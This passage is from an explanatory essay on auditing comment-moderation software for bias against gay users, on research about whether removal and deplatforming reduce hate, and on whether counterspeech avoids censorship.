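With the same rates but only 50 comments per group, the standard error doubles to 6.2 points and the interval runs from about −4 to 20. Because the interval includes zero, the residents couldn't tell whether the software treats the two groups differently. If the true gap is 8 points, the chance of detecting it is about one in four with 50 comments per group and about three in four with 200.

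The residents need 200 acceptable comments, so they will have to collect more than that to allow for the ones the labellers reject. They should also limit how many come from each person. If one person wrote 60 of the 200, the audit would partly measure how the software handles that person's comments.

### Finding the cause

To find out why the software removed a comment, the residents can change one word at a time and resubmit it. The biscuits joke was "Front row for us disgusting queers. I'll bring biscuits." If the software also removes "us lovely queers", it is probably reacting to the slur. If it allows that version but removes "us disgusting librarians", it is probably reacting to the insult. Changing "us" to "you" is the most revealing test, because it makes the joke much more likely to be an attack. If the score doesn't change, the software isn't using the best clue to what the writer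 meant.

One comment can mislead, so the residents should repeat the test on many. Suppose they write 100 harmless sentences in two versions, one with "gay" and one with "straight". The software treats both versions alike in 86 pairs, removes only the "gay" version in 12, and removes only the "straight" version in 2. If the word made no difference, the 14 pairs treated differently would split at least this unevenly only about 1.3% of the time. Pairs like these can give a clear answer with fewer comments because the rest of the sentence stays the same.

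### Publishing and retesting

The published report should include the question, the number of comments, the labels and any results that went against the residents' suspicions. It should leave out comments that could identify someone. The residents should also keep part of the test set unpublished, because a company can easily correct how its system handles the published comments without fixing the underlying fault. Only the unpublished comments will show whether the fault remains.

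The community needs to test again after every change to the model, prompt or threshold. Each retest should also include hostile comments, because the newspaper could close the gap in removal rates by removing almost nothing.

### An audit of reclaimed slurs

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) used several of these steps to test whether the systems that might replace Perspective can distinguish a reclaimed slur from a hostile one. They used the posts from the earlier study, 100 for each of the n-word, the f-word and the b-word. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post.

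The tests covered Perspective and eight language-model systems. Four were built for moderation: OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard. The other four were general-purpose models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and one called WildChat.

Chance and Chang compared each system's answers with the labellers' majority view using *Cohen's kappa*, which measures how far two sets of judgements agree beyond what chance would produce:

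kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose labellers consider 60 of 100 comments reclaimed and 40 hostile, and a system labels 50 reclaimed and 50 hostile. If it assigned those labels at random, it would match the labellers on about 30 reclaimed comments and 20 hostile ones, so chance agreement is 50%. If it matches them on 65, kappa is (0.65 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.30. A negative kappa means the system did worse than guessing.

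The systems' scores for all three words combined ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, so the best system was about as good as the one in this example. For the n-word, only Llama 3.1 scored above zero, at 0.04. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that called every post reclaimed would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt.

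WildGuard flagged every reclaimed slur in the sample as harmful, so a site that used it to filter comments would have lost them all. It may still be good at the job it was made for. Its developers could fairly object to the test, because they built it mainly to spot harmful requests to chatbots, and a tweet isn't a request. Chance and Chang had to treat its "harmful request" flag as a judgement that the slur was hostile. They made similar conversions for Llama Guard 3, which labels text safe or unsafe, and ShieldGemma, which gives a probability that text breaks a policy.

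The human labels are a bigger problem. Labellers had to assume that each post's author belonged to the community and say whether the slur expressed pride, camaraderie or neither. Chance and Chang counted "neither" as hostile, which would make the post about cigarettes hostile. Labellers had also answered a direct question about whether the word was derogatory, and they agreed more on that (0.19 to 0.33) than on the type of reclamation (0.05 to 0.18). The basic test also didn't tell the systems to assume that the author was a member of the community. A good system could therefore score badly, especially on the n-word, where the labellers agreed least.

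The posts were not typical comments either. Of the 300, 141 came from DynaHate, a collection of posts that people wrote to trick a hate speech classifier. The earlier study also picked posts that another classifier had rated either very toxic or not toxic at all. The results are good evidence that these systems struggle with reclaimed slurs, but a site can't use the results to predict how many of its own comments the systems would remove.

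Most of the models date from 2024, and much stronger ones now exist. A small site might still use an older one because it can download and run it cheaply. The residents would have to repeat the test for a newer model.

### How a definition can raise a score

ShieldGemma improved the most when the researchers changed its instructions. They added a sentence to its hate speech policy stating that reclaimed language was not a violation, and its *F1* rose from 0.45 to 0.64. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, which here measures how well a system identifies reclaimed uses.

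A system can raise its F1 without getting any better at telling the two uses apart. Suppose it judges 60 reclaimed and 40 hostile comments, and a new instruction simply makes it more lenient:

| | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reclaimed comments left up, of 60 | 24 | 42 |
| Hostile comments left up, of 40 | 16 | 28 |
| F1 for reclaimed comments | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0 |

Before the change, the system leaves up 40% of each kind of comment, and afterwards 70% of each. Both times it tells the two kinds apart no better than random guessing, but its F1 rises because it leaves up more of the reclaimed comments. On Chance and Chang's posts, a system that left up everything would have had an F1 of about 0.74, well above ShieldGemma's improved score.

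Something similar seems to have happened to ShieldGemma. The extra sentence lowered its estimated probability of a violation by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for hostile ones. The larger drop for reclaimed uses suggests the sentence may have helped a little. But for the n-word the drops were almost equal (0.15 and 0.13), and for the b-word the drop was larger for hostile posts. A site could have achieved much the same by raising its threshold, and either change would have made it miss more hostile comments.

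The researchers gave the models that write explanations a new prompt with definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and Omni-Moderation improved, while Llama 3.1 and WildChat got worse. The models also began to repeat the definitions' wording in their explanations, whichever verdict they gave. But the new prompt also told the models to act as experts in sociolinguistics and to assume that the author belonged to the community. Changing one instruction at a time would have shown which of them changed the results.

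### Tools that let users run their own audits

Users sometimes audit a system without researchers. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) describes how somebody notices odd behaviour and tells others, and how they then test explanations together and press for a remedy. One of its cases is the software Twitter used to crop photos, which users suspected of favouring white faces.

Software can make such audits more systematic. *MonitrLLM* (2026) cites 2022 work by Lam and colleagues, who found that people without technical training could lead large investigations if they had help forming hypotheses, gathering evidence and presenting it. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) names IndieLabel as a tool for auditing classifiers that detect toxic comments. A user labels a few comments, and the tool predicts how they would judge many more and shows where the classifier disagrees.

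This would save the gay residents a lot of reading. But an apparent disagreement may only mean that the tool wrongly predicted the user's opinion, so the user should read and label those comments before reporting a fault.

### Hindu and Chakma communities in Bangladesh

Counting wrongful removals won't reveal insults that software fails to recognize. In *Mod-Guide*, Das, Alam and colleagues (2026) looked for such insults with 11 Hindu and 11 Chakma participants in Bangladesh, where the Chakma are the largest Indigenous ethnic minority. For about a month in late 2024, participants shared posts they found hurtful in private Facebook and WhatsApp groups and explained why. The researchers particularly wanted posts that the majority had dismissed as harmless or that platforms had left up after a report. They collected 132 examples.

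One writer mocked people guarding Hindu temples and offered to help if anyone wanted the idols broken. Participants explained what idols mean in Hindu worship, citing scripture and customs in other religions. The researchers then had GPT-4 judge posts with and without access to these explanations.

In one post, a member of the Bengali majority told people who wanted the army out of the Chittagong hills, where many Chakma live, that they didn't know what they were talking about. On its own, GPT-4 identified nothing insensitive in the post, but when given the explanations, it described the post as dismissive and suggested a more respectful wording. An Indigenous rights expert preferred the second answer. The suggestion could help the writer, but removing the post would remove one side of a political argument.

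The study is weak evidence that the method would work on new comments. The researchers tested GPT-4 on posts from the collection it could look up, so it could find the participants' explanation of the post it was judging. They also had no set of harmless posts, so they could not check whether the explanations made GPT-4 too likely to judge such posts hostile. Two experts reviewed the answers to only ten posts. Even with the explanations, GPT-4 missed an abbreviated obscenity aimed at Indigenous women.

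Fifteen people from majority and minority groups then chose the most useful of five styles of feedback, such as a teacher's or a judge's. Their preferences differed by ethnicity. The researchers found no evidence that preferences differed by religion, but 15 people are too few to rule that out.

The gay residents could still borrow the idea of asking for explanations, because an explanation such as "He's talking about himself" is more useful to a moderator than the label "acceptable".

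### What complaint counts show

Some groups collect complaints instead of running tests. Repro Uncensored, which monitors online censorship, recorded 210 incidents of account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian AI Moderation Mistakes Can Happen at Greater Scale* (2026). The monthly rate was about six times as high in 2026.

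Repro Uncensored takes reports through a public form, so its count depends on how many people know about the form and think it's worth filling in. The sixfold rise in its count therefore doesn't mean wrongful takedowns became six times as common. If Meta wrongly suspended 300 accounts every month in both years, and the group heard about 5% of them at first and 30% once it was better known, its monthly count would rise from 15 to 90.

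The incidents also have different causes. Meta said that most of the Brazilian takedowns followed court orders or electoral rules. Repro Uncensored's *Coordinated Digital Attacks Target Activists Documenting Albania’s Flamingo Revolution* describes attacks on dozens of activists and civic platforms. Neither cause would show that a classifier had misread a post.

Complaints can show auditors where to look. In late November 2026, Repro Uncensored reported that Meta had suspended more than 50 LGBTQ+ accounts in a week, according to Assigned Media's *Meta has a Censorship Problem*. A cluster like that is a good reason to run an audit. An investigator could compare how many accounts had disappeared in a random sample of LGBTQ+ venues and in a matching sample of other venues.

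### Access under the Digital Services Act

The EU's public database of platforms' statements of reasons doesn't depend on who chooses to complain, because platforms have to report each restriction. But it doesn't include the text of the comments or any entries for comments that stayed up. The residents could use it to spot a sudden rise in automated hate speech removals on Instagram, but not to work out how many were mistakes or whether gay users had acceptable comments removed more often than other users did.

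Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers apply through a national regulator for internal data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Their project must concern the serious risks the Act covers, which include effects on fundamental rights such as freedom from discrimination. The researchers must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request if it doesn't have the data or if sharing the data would endanger security or trade secrets.

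A residents' group would probably need a university partner to apply. Article 40 also requires these platforms to give qualifying researchers, including some at nonprofits, access to publicly available data. Researchers can use this data to find hostile comments the system missed, but it doesn't include deleted comments, which are no longer public. None of this applies to a town newspaper, which is far too small.

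Platforms can also obstruct researchers. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers the required access to public data. Where no law requires this access, an auditor can create test accounts, as Shukla and colleagues did on private Twitch streams. This may break a platform's terms, so a group that depends on its account to reach people shouldn't use that account for testing.

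Auditors can also lose access because a product disappears. Once Perspective closes, nobody will be able to repeat Chance and Chang's test of it.

### Who speaks for the community

An audit reflects the views of the people who take part in it. Chance and colleagues recruited their labellers through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, networks for people who work in artificial intelligence. Of the 54 people who applied, 21 finished. The researchers didn't claim that these people represented their communities, and someone outside the field might well have judged the posts differently.

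Most of the Hindu participants in Bangladesh came from disadvantaged castes, which Das and colleagues saw as a counterweight to upper-caste interpretations of Hinduism. But none of the eight researchers was Chakma, and they translated everything into Bengali, the majority's language.

The library town's audit could easily end up with five friends from the same gay social club. Older residents who remember "queer" mainly as an insult might want the biscuits joke removed, and so might people who are not open about their sexuality and never joined a club. The organizers should recruit outside their own circle and publish a general description of who took part. Paying people also helps, because the work is unpleasant and people with free time to volunteer are not typical of the community. Chance and colleagues gave each labeller a $45 gift card and about two weeks to finish, and let people stop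 at any time.

### Getting a company to act

User-led audits have prompted large companies to change algorithms or stop using them, according to *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023). Twitter, for example, largely stopped cropping photos automatically in 2021. That case was unusually easy because anyone could see the fault in a pair of photos and Twitter could fix it by showing the whole picture. It is harder to demonstrate how often a moderation system wrongly removes comments, and reducing those errors may mean leaving up more insults.

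Publicity may get individual accounts back without correcting the system that suspended them. Wells (2026) reported in *Meta restores LGBTQ+ Instagram accounts after unexplained suspensions* that Meta had restored the accounts of several LGBTQ+ venues, publications and community figures in September 2026. The 50 suspensions that Repro Uncensored counted came two months later.

Some groups therefore use pressure that lasts longer than a news story. In CIVICUS Lens' *SOCIAL MEDIA* (2026), Repro Uncensored's director discussed legal action against Meta in the Netherlands. 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group that has documented Meta's moderation for five years, took its concerns to the company's shareholders, according to its *2026 Mid-Year Report* (2026). Meta also responds formally to the Oversight Board's recommendations and had answered 326 by the end of 2025, according to its *H2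 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. Even a refusal gives outsiders a public position to check against later results.

The residents have more influence over their local newspaper, and the newspaper has some over its software supplier. EFF recommends that companies regularly audit their outside suppliers as well as their own systems, and publish the results of their human rights assessments. The newspaper could include a right to test the software in its contract and refuse to renew if the gap remains. Before buying, it should also ask whether it can change the rule and the threshold, because otherwise an audit may find a fault that only the supplier can fix.

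## What removal achieves

The gay residents' audit shows how often the newspaper's software removes comments that broke no rule, but a correct removal is only worth making if it does some good. Suppose the software takes down the first library comment, "Queers are disgusting. Keep them out of the library." The removal could have four effects, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

- Fewer people read the insult. Measuring this takes an estimate of how many people would have seen the comment and how many saw it before it came down.
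- The author behaves differently. The test is what he posts next, compared with a similar author whose comment stayed up.
- Other people learn the rule and keep to it. Their later comments would show this, provided they knew about the removal.
- The hostility moves elsewhere. To find out, researchers have to follow people to other sites.

### Readers who never see the comment

The sooner a site removes a comment, the more readers it spares. If 400 people would eventually read the library insult, 300 of them on the first day, removing it after a day spares the other 100.

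Removal spared few Twitter readers from hateful tweets before the company's sale in 2022. Tonneau and colleagues estimated that a typical user came across one hateful tweet every two days. Twitter is known to have acted against only 8.6% of hateful tweets within five months, by suspending the accounts that posted them. Other hateful tweets also disappeared, but their authors may have deleted some of them. Hateful tweets were only slightly more likely to disappear than other tweets, and the ones that spread fastest were no more likely to disappear than the rest.

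The researchers then simulated a better system. Software ranks tweets by how hateful they look and how quickly they are spreading, and moderators read from the top of the list. With the number of moderators Twitter reportedly had, this would have prevented about a quarter of exposure to hate, averaged over six languages. Preventing 80% of exposure to hate in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. The researchers couldn't see how many views tweets got, so these estimates use early likes and replies instead. A newspaper could apply the same idea by checking its busiest threads first.

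### Comparing comments on either side of a threshold

It is harder to find out whether removal changes anyone's behaviour. People whose comments a site removes are ruder than average to begin with, so comparing them with everyone else would make removal look useless or harmful. A platform could remove only a random selection of rule-breaking comments and compare how the commenters behave afterwards, but it would have to leave up some threats on purpose.

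Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, avoided this problem by using Facebook's own thresholds. Cheng worked at Meta, and the team had data on 412 million public comments, written in English by adults in the United States between June and August 2022. Facebook's software scored each comment on how likely it was to break the rule against violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold from anyone who hadn't chosen to see all comments. If a comment scored above a second, higher threshold, Facebook deleted it and warned the person who wrote it.

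Suppose the higher threshold is 0.90. Comments that score 0.901 are hardly any worse than comments that score 0.899, and the people who write them are similar too. But Facebook usually deletes only the higher-scoring comments, so if the two groups of people behave differently afterwards, the deletion is probably the reason.

In practice, Facebook may delete a comment that scored just below the threshold because a user reported it, and keep one that scored just above because another system protected it. Suppose Facebook deletes 20% of the comments just below the threshold and 70% of those just above. Over the next week, authors just below the threshold write an average of 0.30 rule-breaking comments each, and authors just above it write 0.25. The difference is 0.05, but crossing the threshold raised the deletion rate by only 50 percentage points. Deleting a comment therefore reduces its author's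 rule-breaking comments that week by an average of 0.05 / 0.5, or 0.10.

Statisticians call this method *fuzzy regression discontinuity*. Too few comments land exactly on a threshold, so the researchers also used comments a little further away and gave them less weight.

The method measures only the effect of deleting borderline comments, which may differ from that of deleting blatant ones. It also compares deleting a comment with hiding it, because Facebook normally hid comments that scored just below the deletion threshold. Deletion might look more effective if compared with leaving the comment in full view.

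### How authors and threads changed

The table gives results for authors with no recent violations and for threads with 20 or fewer earlier comments. "Rule-breaking" means Facebook later hid or deleted the comment.

| | Average just below the threshold | Effect of deletion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Author's rule-breaking comments, next 7 days | 0.23 | −0.12 |
| All the author's posts and comments, next 7 days | 13 | −4.6 |
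| Later rule-breaking comments in the thread | 1.5 | −0.95 |
| All later comments in the thread | 27.7 | −13.2 |

In the week after Facebook deleted one of their comments, people broke the rules about half as often and posted about a third less. Over four weeks, they still broke the rules less, but the drop in posting was no longer clear. Deletion seems to have discouraged them from breaking the rules without driving them away. The effect was similar for repeat offenders, whom Facebook also suspended for a day.

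Deleting a comment also prevented almost 0.9 rule-breaking comments per thread from people other than its author. Part of the reason is that total comments fell by nearly half. But rule-breaking comments fell by more than 60%, so the remaining comments were probably milder as well. In longer threads, deletion had no clear effect, perhaps because fewer people would have noticed the comment anyway.

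These other people can't have learned the rule from the deletion, because Facebook left no sign that it had deleted anything. A more likely explanation is that people reply to threats with threats of their own, and they can't reply to one they haven't seen.

Hiding a comment had no clear effect on its author or on the thread. This result comes from milder comments at the hiding threshold, so hiding worse ones might still have an effect.

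A newspaper should be careful about applying these results to insults, because the study covered only the rule against violence. The researchers also relied on Facebook's moderation to count violations, so a commenter who learned to phrase threats in ways the software missed would appear to have stopped making them.

### Explaining the removal

Facebook sent its warning along with the deletion, so the study can't show how much of the author's improvement came from each. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues cite earlier research on Reddit in which explaining removals reduced later rule-breaking. That is plausible because an author who receives no reason has to guess what he did wrong. The first library commenter might assume that the newspaper bans the word "queers" and repeat the comment with a different word.

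A useful explanation would state the problem and what the commenter may still say: "We removed your comment because it called for keeping gay people out of a public building. You are welcome to criticize the library's programme." The newspaper could also leave a short notice where the comment had been, so that other readers learn the rule without reading the insult. They couldn't learn it from Facebook's silent deletions.

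A site can test the effect of explaining removals more easily than the effect of removal, because it doesn't have to leave any insults up. The newspaper could send a detailed explanation to half of the commenters whose posts it removes, chosen at random, and a brief one to the rest, then compare their later comments. With 25 removals a week, it would need several months to collect enough cases.

### Closing a whole community

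In the summer of 2015, Reddit went much further than deleting single comments and banned r/fatpeoplehate, where more than 150,000 subscribers could mock pictures of overweight people, and a racist community with over 20,000 subscribers. Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017), in *You Can't Stay Here*, studied about 25,000 people who had posted at least five times in one of these communities. They paired each person with a user of similar communities that Reddit had not banned, matched on account age, votes received on comments and how much they posted.

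After the ban, 21% of r/fatpeoplehate's users stopped posting on Reddit, compared with 10% of the matched users. For the racist community, the figures were 19% and 16%. To study the people who stayed, the researchers listed words typical of the two communities, leaving out those that people mostly used harmlessly. The gap in the use of these hateful words between each community's users and their matches shrank by 91% for r/fatpeoplehate and 81% for the racist community. With a longer list that nobody had checked by hand, it shrank by 82% and 59%.

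Some of this fall was probably automatic, because people who used these words mainly inside the banned communities could no longer post there. Their behaviour elsewhere on Reddit is more informative. The researchers identified hundreds of communities where these users at least doubled their posting after the ban, and found no significant increase in hateful words by either the newcomers or existing members. Reddit had closed several copycat communities before they could grow. The word lists would have missed any new insults, but the ban doesn't seem to have spread hateful language to the rest of Reddit.

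### Removing an organization's leaders

Facebook has sometimes removed the core members of a hate organization and left its followers' accounts alone. In *Disrupting hate* (2023), Thomas and Wahedi, who both worked at Meta, examined six such operations, each of which removed several hundred people at once. They tracked 26,359 users who had seen or interacted with the removed members' posts.

The timing of each operation depended on when investigators had enough evidence, so some audiences lost their organization's leaders weeks before others did. The researchers could therefore compare audiences that had just lost their leaders with audiences that hadn't yet. After an operation, followers saw nearly 0.5 fewer hateful posts per day, down from an average of 4.9. They saw less hate even when the researchers excluded everything the removed members had written, so on average they did not replace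 those members' posts with hate from other sources on Facebook.

At first, the quarter of followers who had viewed the organization's posts most saw and wrote more hateful posts, but within two months they too were seeing and writing fewer than they would have without the removal. A site that judged such a removal after a week could wrongly conclude that it had backfired.

The study relied on Facebook's own classifier to label posts as hateful. The researchers couldn't see what followers did on other platforms or compare removal with answering hateful posts.

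### Whether the hostility just moves

Critics of removal argue that it only relocates hate. In *Behind the Counter*, Ping, Kumar and colleagues (2024) warn that bans can disperse hateful speech or push people to less regulated sites, and give this as one reason researchers are interested in counterspeech. Some users do move. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found 1,536 usernames from r/fatpeoplehate on Voat, a rival site, and thought that Reddit's ban had probably not made the internet as a whole any less hateful.

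Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, followed two communities that moved from Reddit to websites of their own. Reddit banned r/Incels, for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate, in 2017. In 2020 it stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, from posting. The researchers collected everything posted in the 120 days before and after each move:

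| | r/The_Donald | r/Incels |
|---|---:|---:|
| Immediate change in daily posts | −55% | −73% |
| People posting, before | 80,002 | 18,088 |
| People posting, after | 38,510 | 2,270 |
| Total posts, before | 2.95 million | 358,000 |
| Total posts, after | 2.67 million | 411,000 |

Posting in both communities fell sharply right after the move, but later regained much of its earlier level. In the four months after the move, The_Donald's members wrote only about 10% fewer posts than in the four months before, and the Incels members wrote about 15% more. Some days are missing from the Reddit data, so the earlier totals may be slightly low. The_Donald's recovery coincided with the protests over the killing of George Floyd.

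The loss of people lasted longer. The_Donald lost half of its participants and Incels lost seven in eight, and fewer new people joined. Those who moved had been among the heaviest posters on Reddit, but the ones the researchers matched by username typically posted less on the new site.

The people who moved may also have become more hostile. Perspective's toxicity scores rose among The_Donald's members. Among posts that mentioned the group's favourite targets, such as Democrats, the share that Perspective rated toxic jumped by about 42% after the move, then slowly declined. The matched users also became more toxic, so the jump wasn't only due to milder members dropping out. The Incels community showed no significant change. If the toxic share rose by 42% across all posts by The_Donald's members, the 55% drop in their posting right after the move would have meant about 36% fewer toxic posts.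 That reduction would have shrunk as they began to post more again.

A campaign to force the harassment forum Kiwi Farms offline drove away about 87% of its casual users, but half of its core members stayed, according to HackerNoon's *How Hard Is It to Deplatform Online Hate Communities*. New members arrived and became more toxic over their first few weeks. Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli (2023), in *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media*, found less sign of growing hostility on Gettr, an alternative to Twitter. People banned from Twitter posted much the same things on Gettr as people who still used both sites, but were more likely to stay.

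Most of these studies count what people post rather than what they read. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) criticizes earlier work for this and for not checking everywhere users might have gone. It found that banned influencers lost attention across the internet as a whole.

The best evidence for displacement comes from Parler, a social network popular with the far right. Amazon stopped hosting it on January 11, 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, and it was offline for more than six weeks. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) compared Parler's users with similar people who used other fringe sites. It used records of the sites and apps people visited, which included people who read without posting. On phones, the shutdown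 cut the chance that a Parler user would visit Parler on a given day by 17.6 percentage points, but raised the chance of a visit to another fringe site by 15.9 points. The pattern was similar on computers. Overall, Parler's users were about as active on fringe sites as before.

Parler's users had already sought out a fringe site, so it was easy for them to find another. Many people on Reddit or Facebook come across a hateful community by chance, and they are less likely to follow it to a website they have never heard of. The claim that removal merely displaces hate is therefore roughly right for committed members but wrong for the wider audience. If the newspaper bans the first library commenter, he may well repeat his views in a private group, but the gay residents who read the newspaper's page won't have to see them, and neither will people who came to find out when the event starts.

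A smaller group could still do more harm if its members encourage one another to commit violence, and counting posts won't reveal that.

### Germany's law and attacks on refugees

From January 2018, Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) threatened large platforms with fines of up to €50 million if they failed to remove hateful content promptly after a user reported it. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) studied the law's effects, including its effect on offline violence.

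The researchers first collected 811,332 tweets containing the German word for "refugee" and scored their toxicity with Perspective. Among the quarter of users who had been most toxic before the law, toxicity fell by 19% of the average score. Part of that fall may be a statistical effect, because people picked for their worst behaviour tend to look better later. Among followers of the far-right party AfD, who were not picked for their toxicity, the fall was only 5%. The researchers also had only the tweets that were still online, so they couldn't tell whether toxicity fell because tweets were removed or because people restrained themselves.

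A fall in toxicity doesn't mean that people changed their minds, and surveys found no improvement in social media users' attitudes to refugees. The larger fall roughly equals the difference between the toxicity scores for "refugee scum must be removed from Germany" and "these refugees should get out of Germany". In *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, Müller and Schwarz (2025) suggest that language models could deliberately soften hateful posts in this way instead of removing them, which may distort online discussion.

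The researchers then compared attacks on refugees across German municipalities, using the number of followers per resident of the AfD's Facebook page. If the law worked by reducing online hate, attacks should have fallen most where many people had been reading it. For each standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) by which a municipality's following exceeded the average, attacks fell by an extra 1%. The effect was about twice as large for attacks by groups as for attacks by one person, which suggests that the law made attacks harder to organize.

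To estimate a national total, which that comparison can't give, the researchers combined figures from other countries into a "synthetic Germany" whose hate crime had followed the same course as the real Germany's before the law. After the law, the real Germany had roughly 250 fewer violent hate crimes a year than the synthetic one. Another event in Germany at about the same time could explain part of the gap, so this figure is less certain than the results from Facebook's thresholds.

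The evidence on crime still helps to assess displacement, because it includes attacks wherever the attackers planned them. VOX-Pol's *Escape Routes* describes far-right activists in Germany using their accounts on large platforms to direct followers to alternative sites. So some hate moved, but apparently not enough to cancel out the fall in violence. The large platforms also gained users, by about 8% relative to sites that the law didn't cover and to other countries, perhaps because some people prefer a site with fewer insults.

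### When a platform removes less

If removal reduces hostility, hostility should rise when a platform relaxes its enforcement. Twitter, now X, is an imperfect test of this because its new owners cut back moderation after Elon Musk's takeover in late 2022, but the takeover also changed who used the site. *X-pressing Intimacy* (2026) lists research on hate speech after the takeover alongside research on people leaving for Mastodon, a rival network, and on changes in how academics and environmentalists took part. If polite users leave, hateful posts make up a larger share of the total even if their number doesn't rise.

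Twitter was already leaving up most hateful tweets, so it had less enforcement to relax than many people assume. If hate did increase, the news that the rules had changed may have mattered more than any drop in removals. People who hear that a site has stopped enforcing a rule may break it more often, even if moderators still enforce it.

Meta's loosening of its rules and enforcement in January 2025 is just as hard to interpret, because the rise in threats against members of Congress coincided with a change of president. Meta could run a much better test by comparing what happened next in two groups of threads: those where a comment scored between the old removal threshold and the new, higher one, and so stayed up, and those where a comment scored just above the new threshold and was removed. Meta has the scores and the comments, and its 2022 study used the same method.

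## Whether answering instead of removing avoids censorship

Removing a hostile comment can spare readers and improve its author's behaviour, but it also stops people from reading something that somebody wanted to say. Advocates of answering think a site can oppose hostility without doing that. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Censorship prevents speech from being heard.
2. A reply doesn't prevent any speech from being heard.
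3. So a reply isn't censorship.

The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject one of its premises. The first, that censorship requires removing something, may be too narrow, because people also keep quiet out of fear when nothing has been removed. The second, that a comment stays up when it is answered, can be false, because the commenter may delete it after reading the reply.

### Mill and Brandeis

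John Stuart Mill made the classic case against silencing people in *On Liberty* (1859). A suppressed opinion may be true, and anyone who suppresses it because he is sure it is false treats himself as infallible. It may be mostly false but contain part of the truth. Even if it is entirely false, people who never hear their own opinion challenged come to hold it as a prejudice and forget the reasons for it. Mill therefore thought silencing somebody harms the people who would have listened, especially those who disagree with him.

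These reasons protect "The library should stick to books" better than "Queers are disgusting", which gives readers little to argue with. But Mill didn't want the law to punish abusive language either, partly because people tend to find any forceful opponent offensive.

Mill's work also creates a problem for the first premise, because he didn't think the law was the only way to silence people. He wanted to limit "the moral coercion of public opinion" as well as legal penalties, and he warned that social tyranny "leaves fewer means of escape" than many kinds of political oppression. He wrote that in England stigma suppressed opinions more effectively than the courts did, and that it led people to disguise their opinions without changing them. A reply can stigmatize an opinion in the same way.

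The American version of the argument comes from Justice Louis Brandeis's separate opinion in a 1927 Supreme Court case, reprinted in Teaching American History's *Whitney v. California*. Charlotte Anita Whitney had helped to found the Communist Labor Party of California, and the state convicted her under a law against groups that advocated crime or violence for political ends. The Court upheld her conviction. Brandeis accepted the result but rejected much of the reasoning, and wrote that the remedy for bad ideas is "more speech, not enforced silence".

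That famous phrase is only the end of a sentence in which Brandeis recommended more speech "if there be time" to expose falsehoods through discussion. He allowed suppression in an emergency, when serious harm would come before anyone could answer. He was also writing about sending people to prison for joining a party, which is a different question from whether a newspaper must print every letter it receives. And there is less time to answer an insult than a doctrine, because a gay resident who reads the first library comment has been insulted by the end of the sentence.

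Freedom Forum's *'More Speech, Not Enforced Silence'* still presents the principle mainly as a limit on government. Alkiviadou, in *We Don't Need to Silence Speech to Counter Hate*, also applies it to platforms. Alkiviadou argues that takedowns remove lawful speech, fall hardest on marginalized groups, push people to other sites and give authoritarian governments a model to copy, whereas replies work by "persuasion rather than punishment".

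The Future of Free Speech's *A Toolkit on Using Counterspeech to Tackle Online Hate Speech* also prefers replies by ordinary users to laws and platform moderation. One of its reasons is that group norms influence how people speak more than law does. That may well be true, but Mill worried about group norms. People follow a norm partly because they expect trouble if they break it.

### Who counts as a censor

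Censorship is clearest when a government does it, because a government can punish someone wherever in the country he speaks. If the town newspaper removes a comment, its author can still post it on his own page or read it aloud in the square, so the newspaper has refused to publish him without silencing him. The difference shrinks as a site grows. If nearly everyone in town talks on one platform, a ban from it comes close to a ban from local debate.

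US law treats a site's refusal as part of the site's own freedom of speech. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws that limited how large platforms could moderate, and the Texas law forbade them to "censor" users because of their viewpoint. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court sent challenges to both laws back to lower courts, which had not worked out everything the laws covered. But the majority said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and ranks posts for its main feed, much as a newspaper editor does, and that Texas could not override those choices to get a better balance of opinions. Goldman (2024) points out that the Court did not decide whether the laws were constitutional.

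The Texas ban covered labelling and demoting a post as well as removing it. By that definition, a newspaper would be censoring the first library comment if it attached a critical note because of the comment's viewpoint. The definition seems too broad, since readers could still see the comment and decide whether the note was fair.

The justices also relied on an earlier decision that Florida could not force a newspaper to print a reply from a political candidate it had criticized. A law that makes somebody publish a reply can therefore interfere with freedom of speech, even though it adds speech.

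A legal right to remove comments doesn't make every removal harmless. The Court also relied on a case that had allowed the organizers of a Boston parade to exclude a gay and lesbian group. The same principle would protect a newspaper whether it removed "Keep them out of the library" or the biscuits joke.

Removals under state pressure are harder to classify, because a company makes the decision but may be obeying a government. Germany's Network Enforcement Act, for example, backed its demands with large fines. If the platform would have removed the comment without the threat, the removal was its own editorial choice. Otherwise the state has silenced somebody, who may find that hard to challenge because the company's name is on the decision. A law that fines companies for leaving comments up, but not for removing too many, also gives them a reason to remove any comment they are unsure about,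 including lawful ones.

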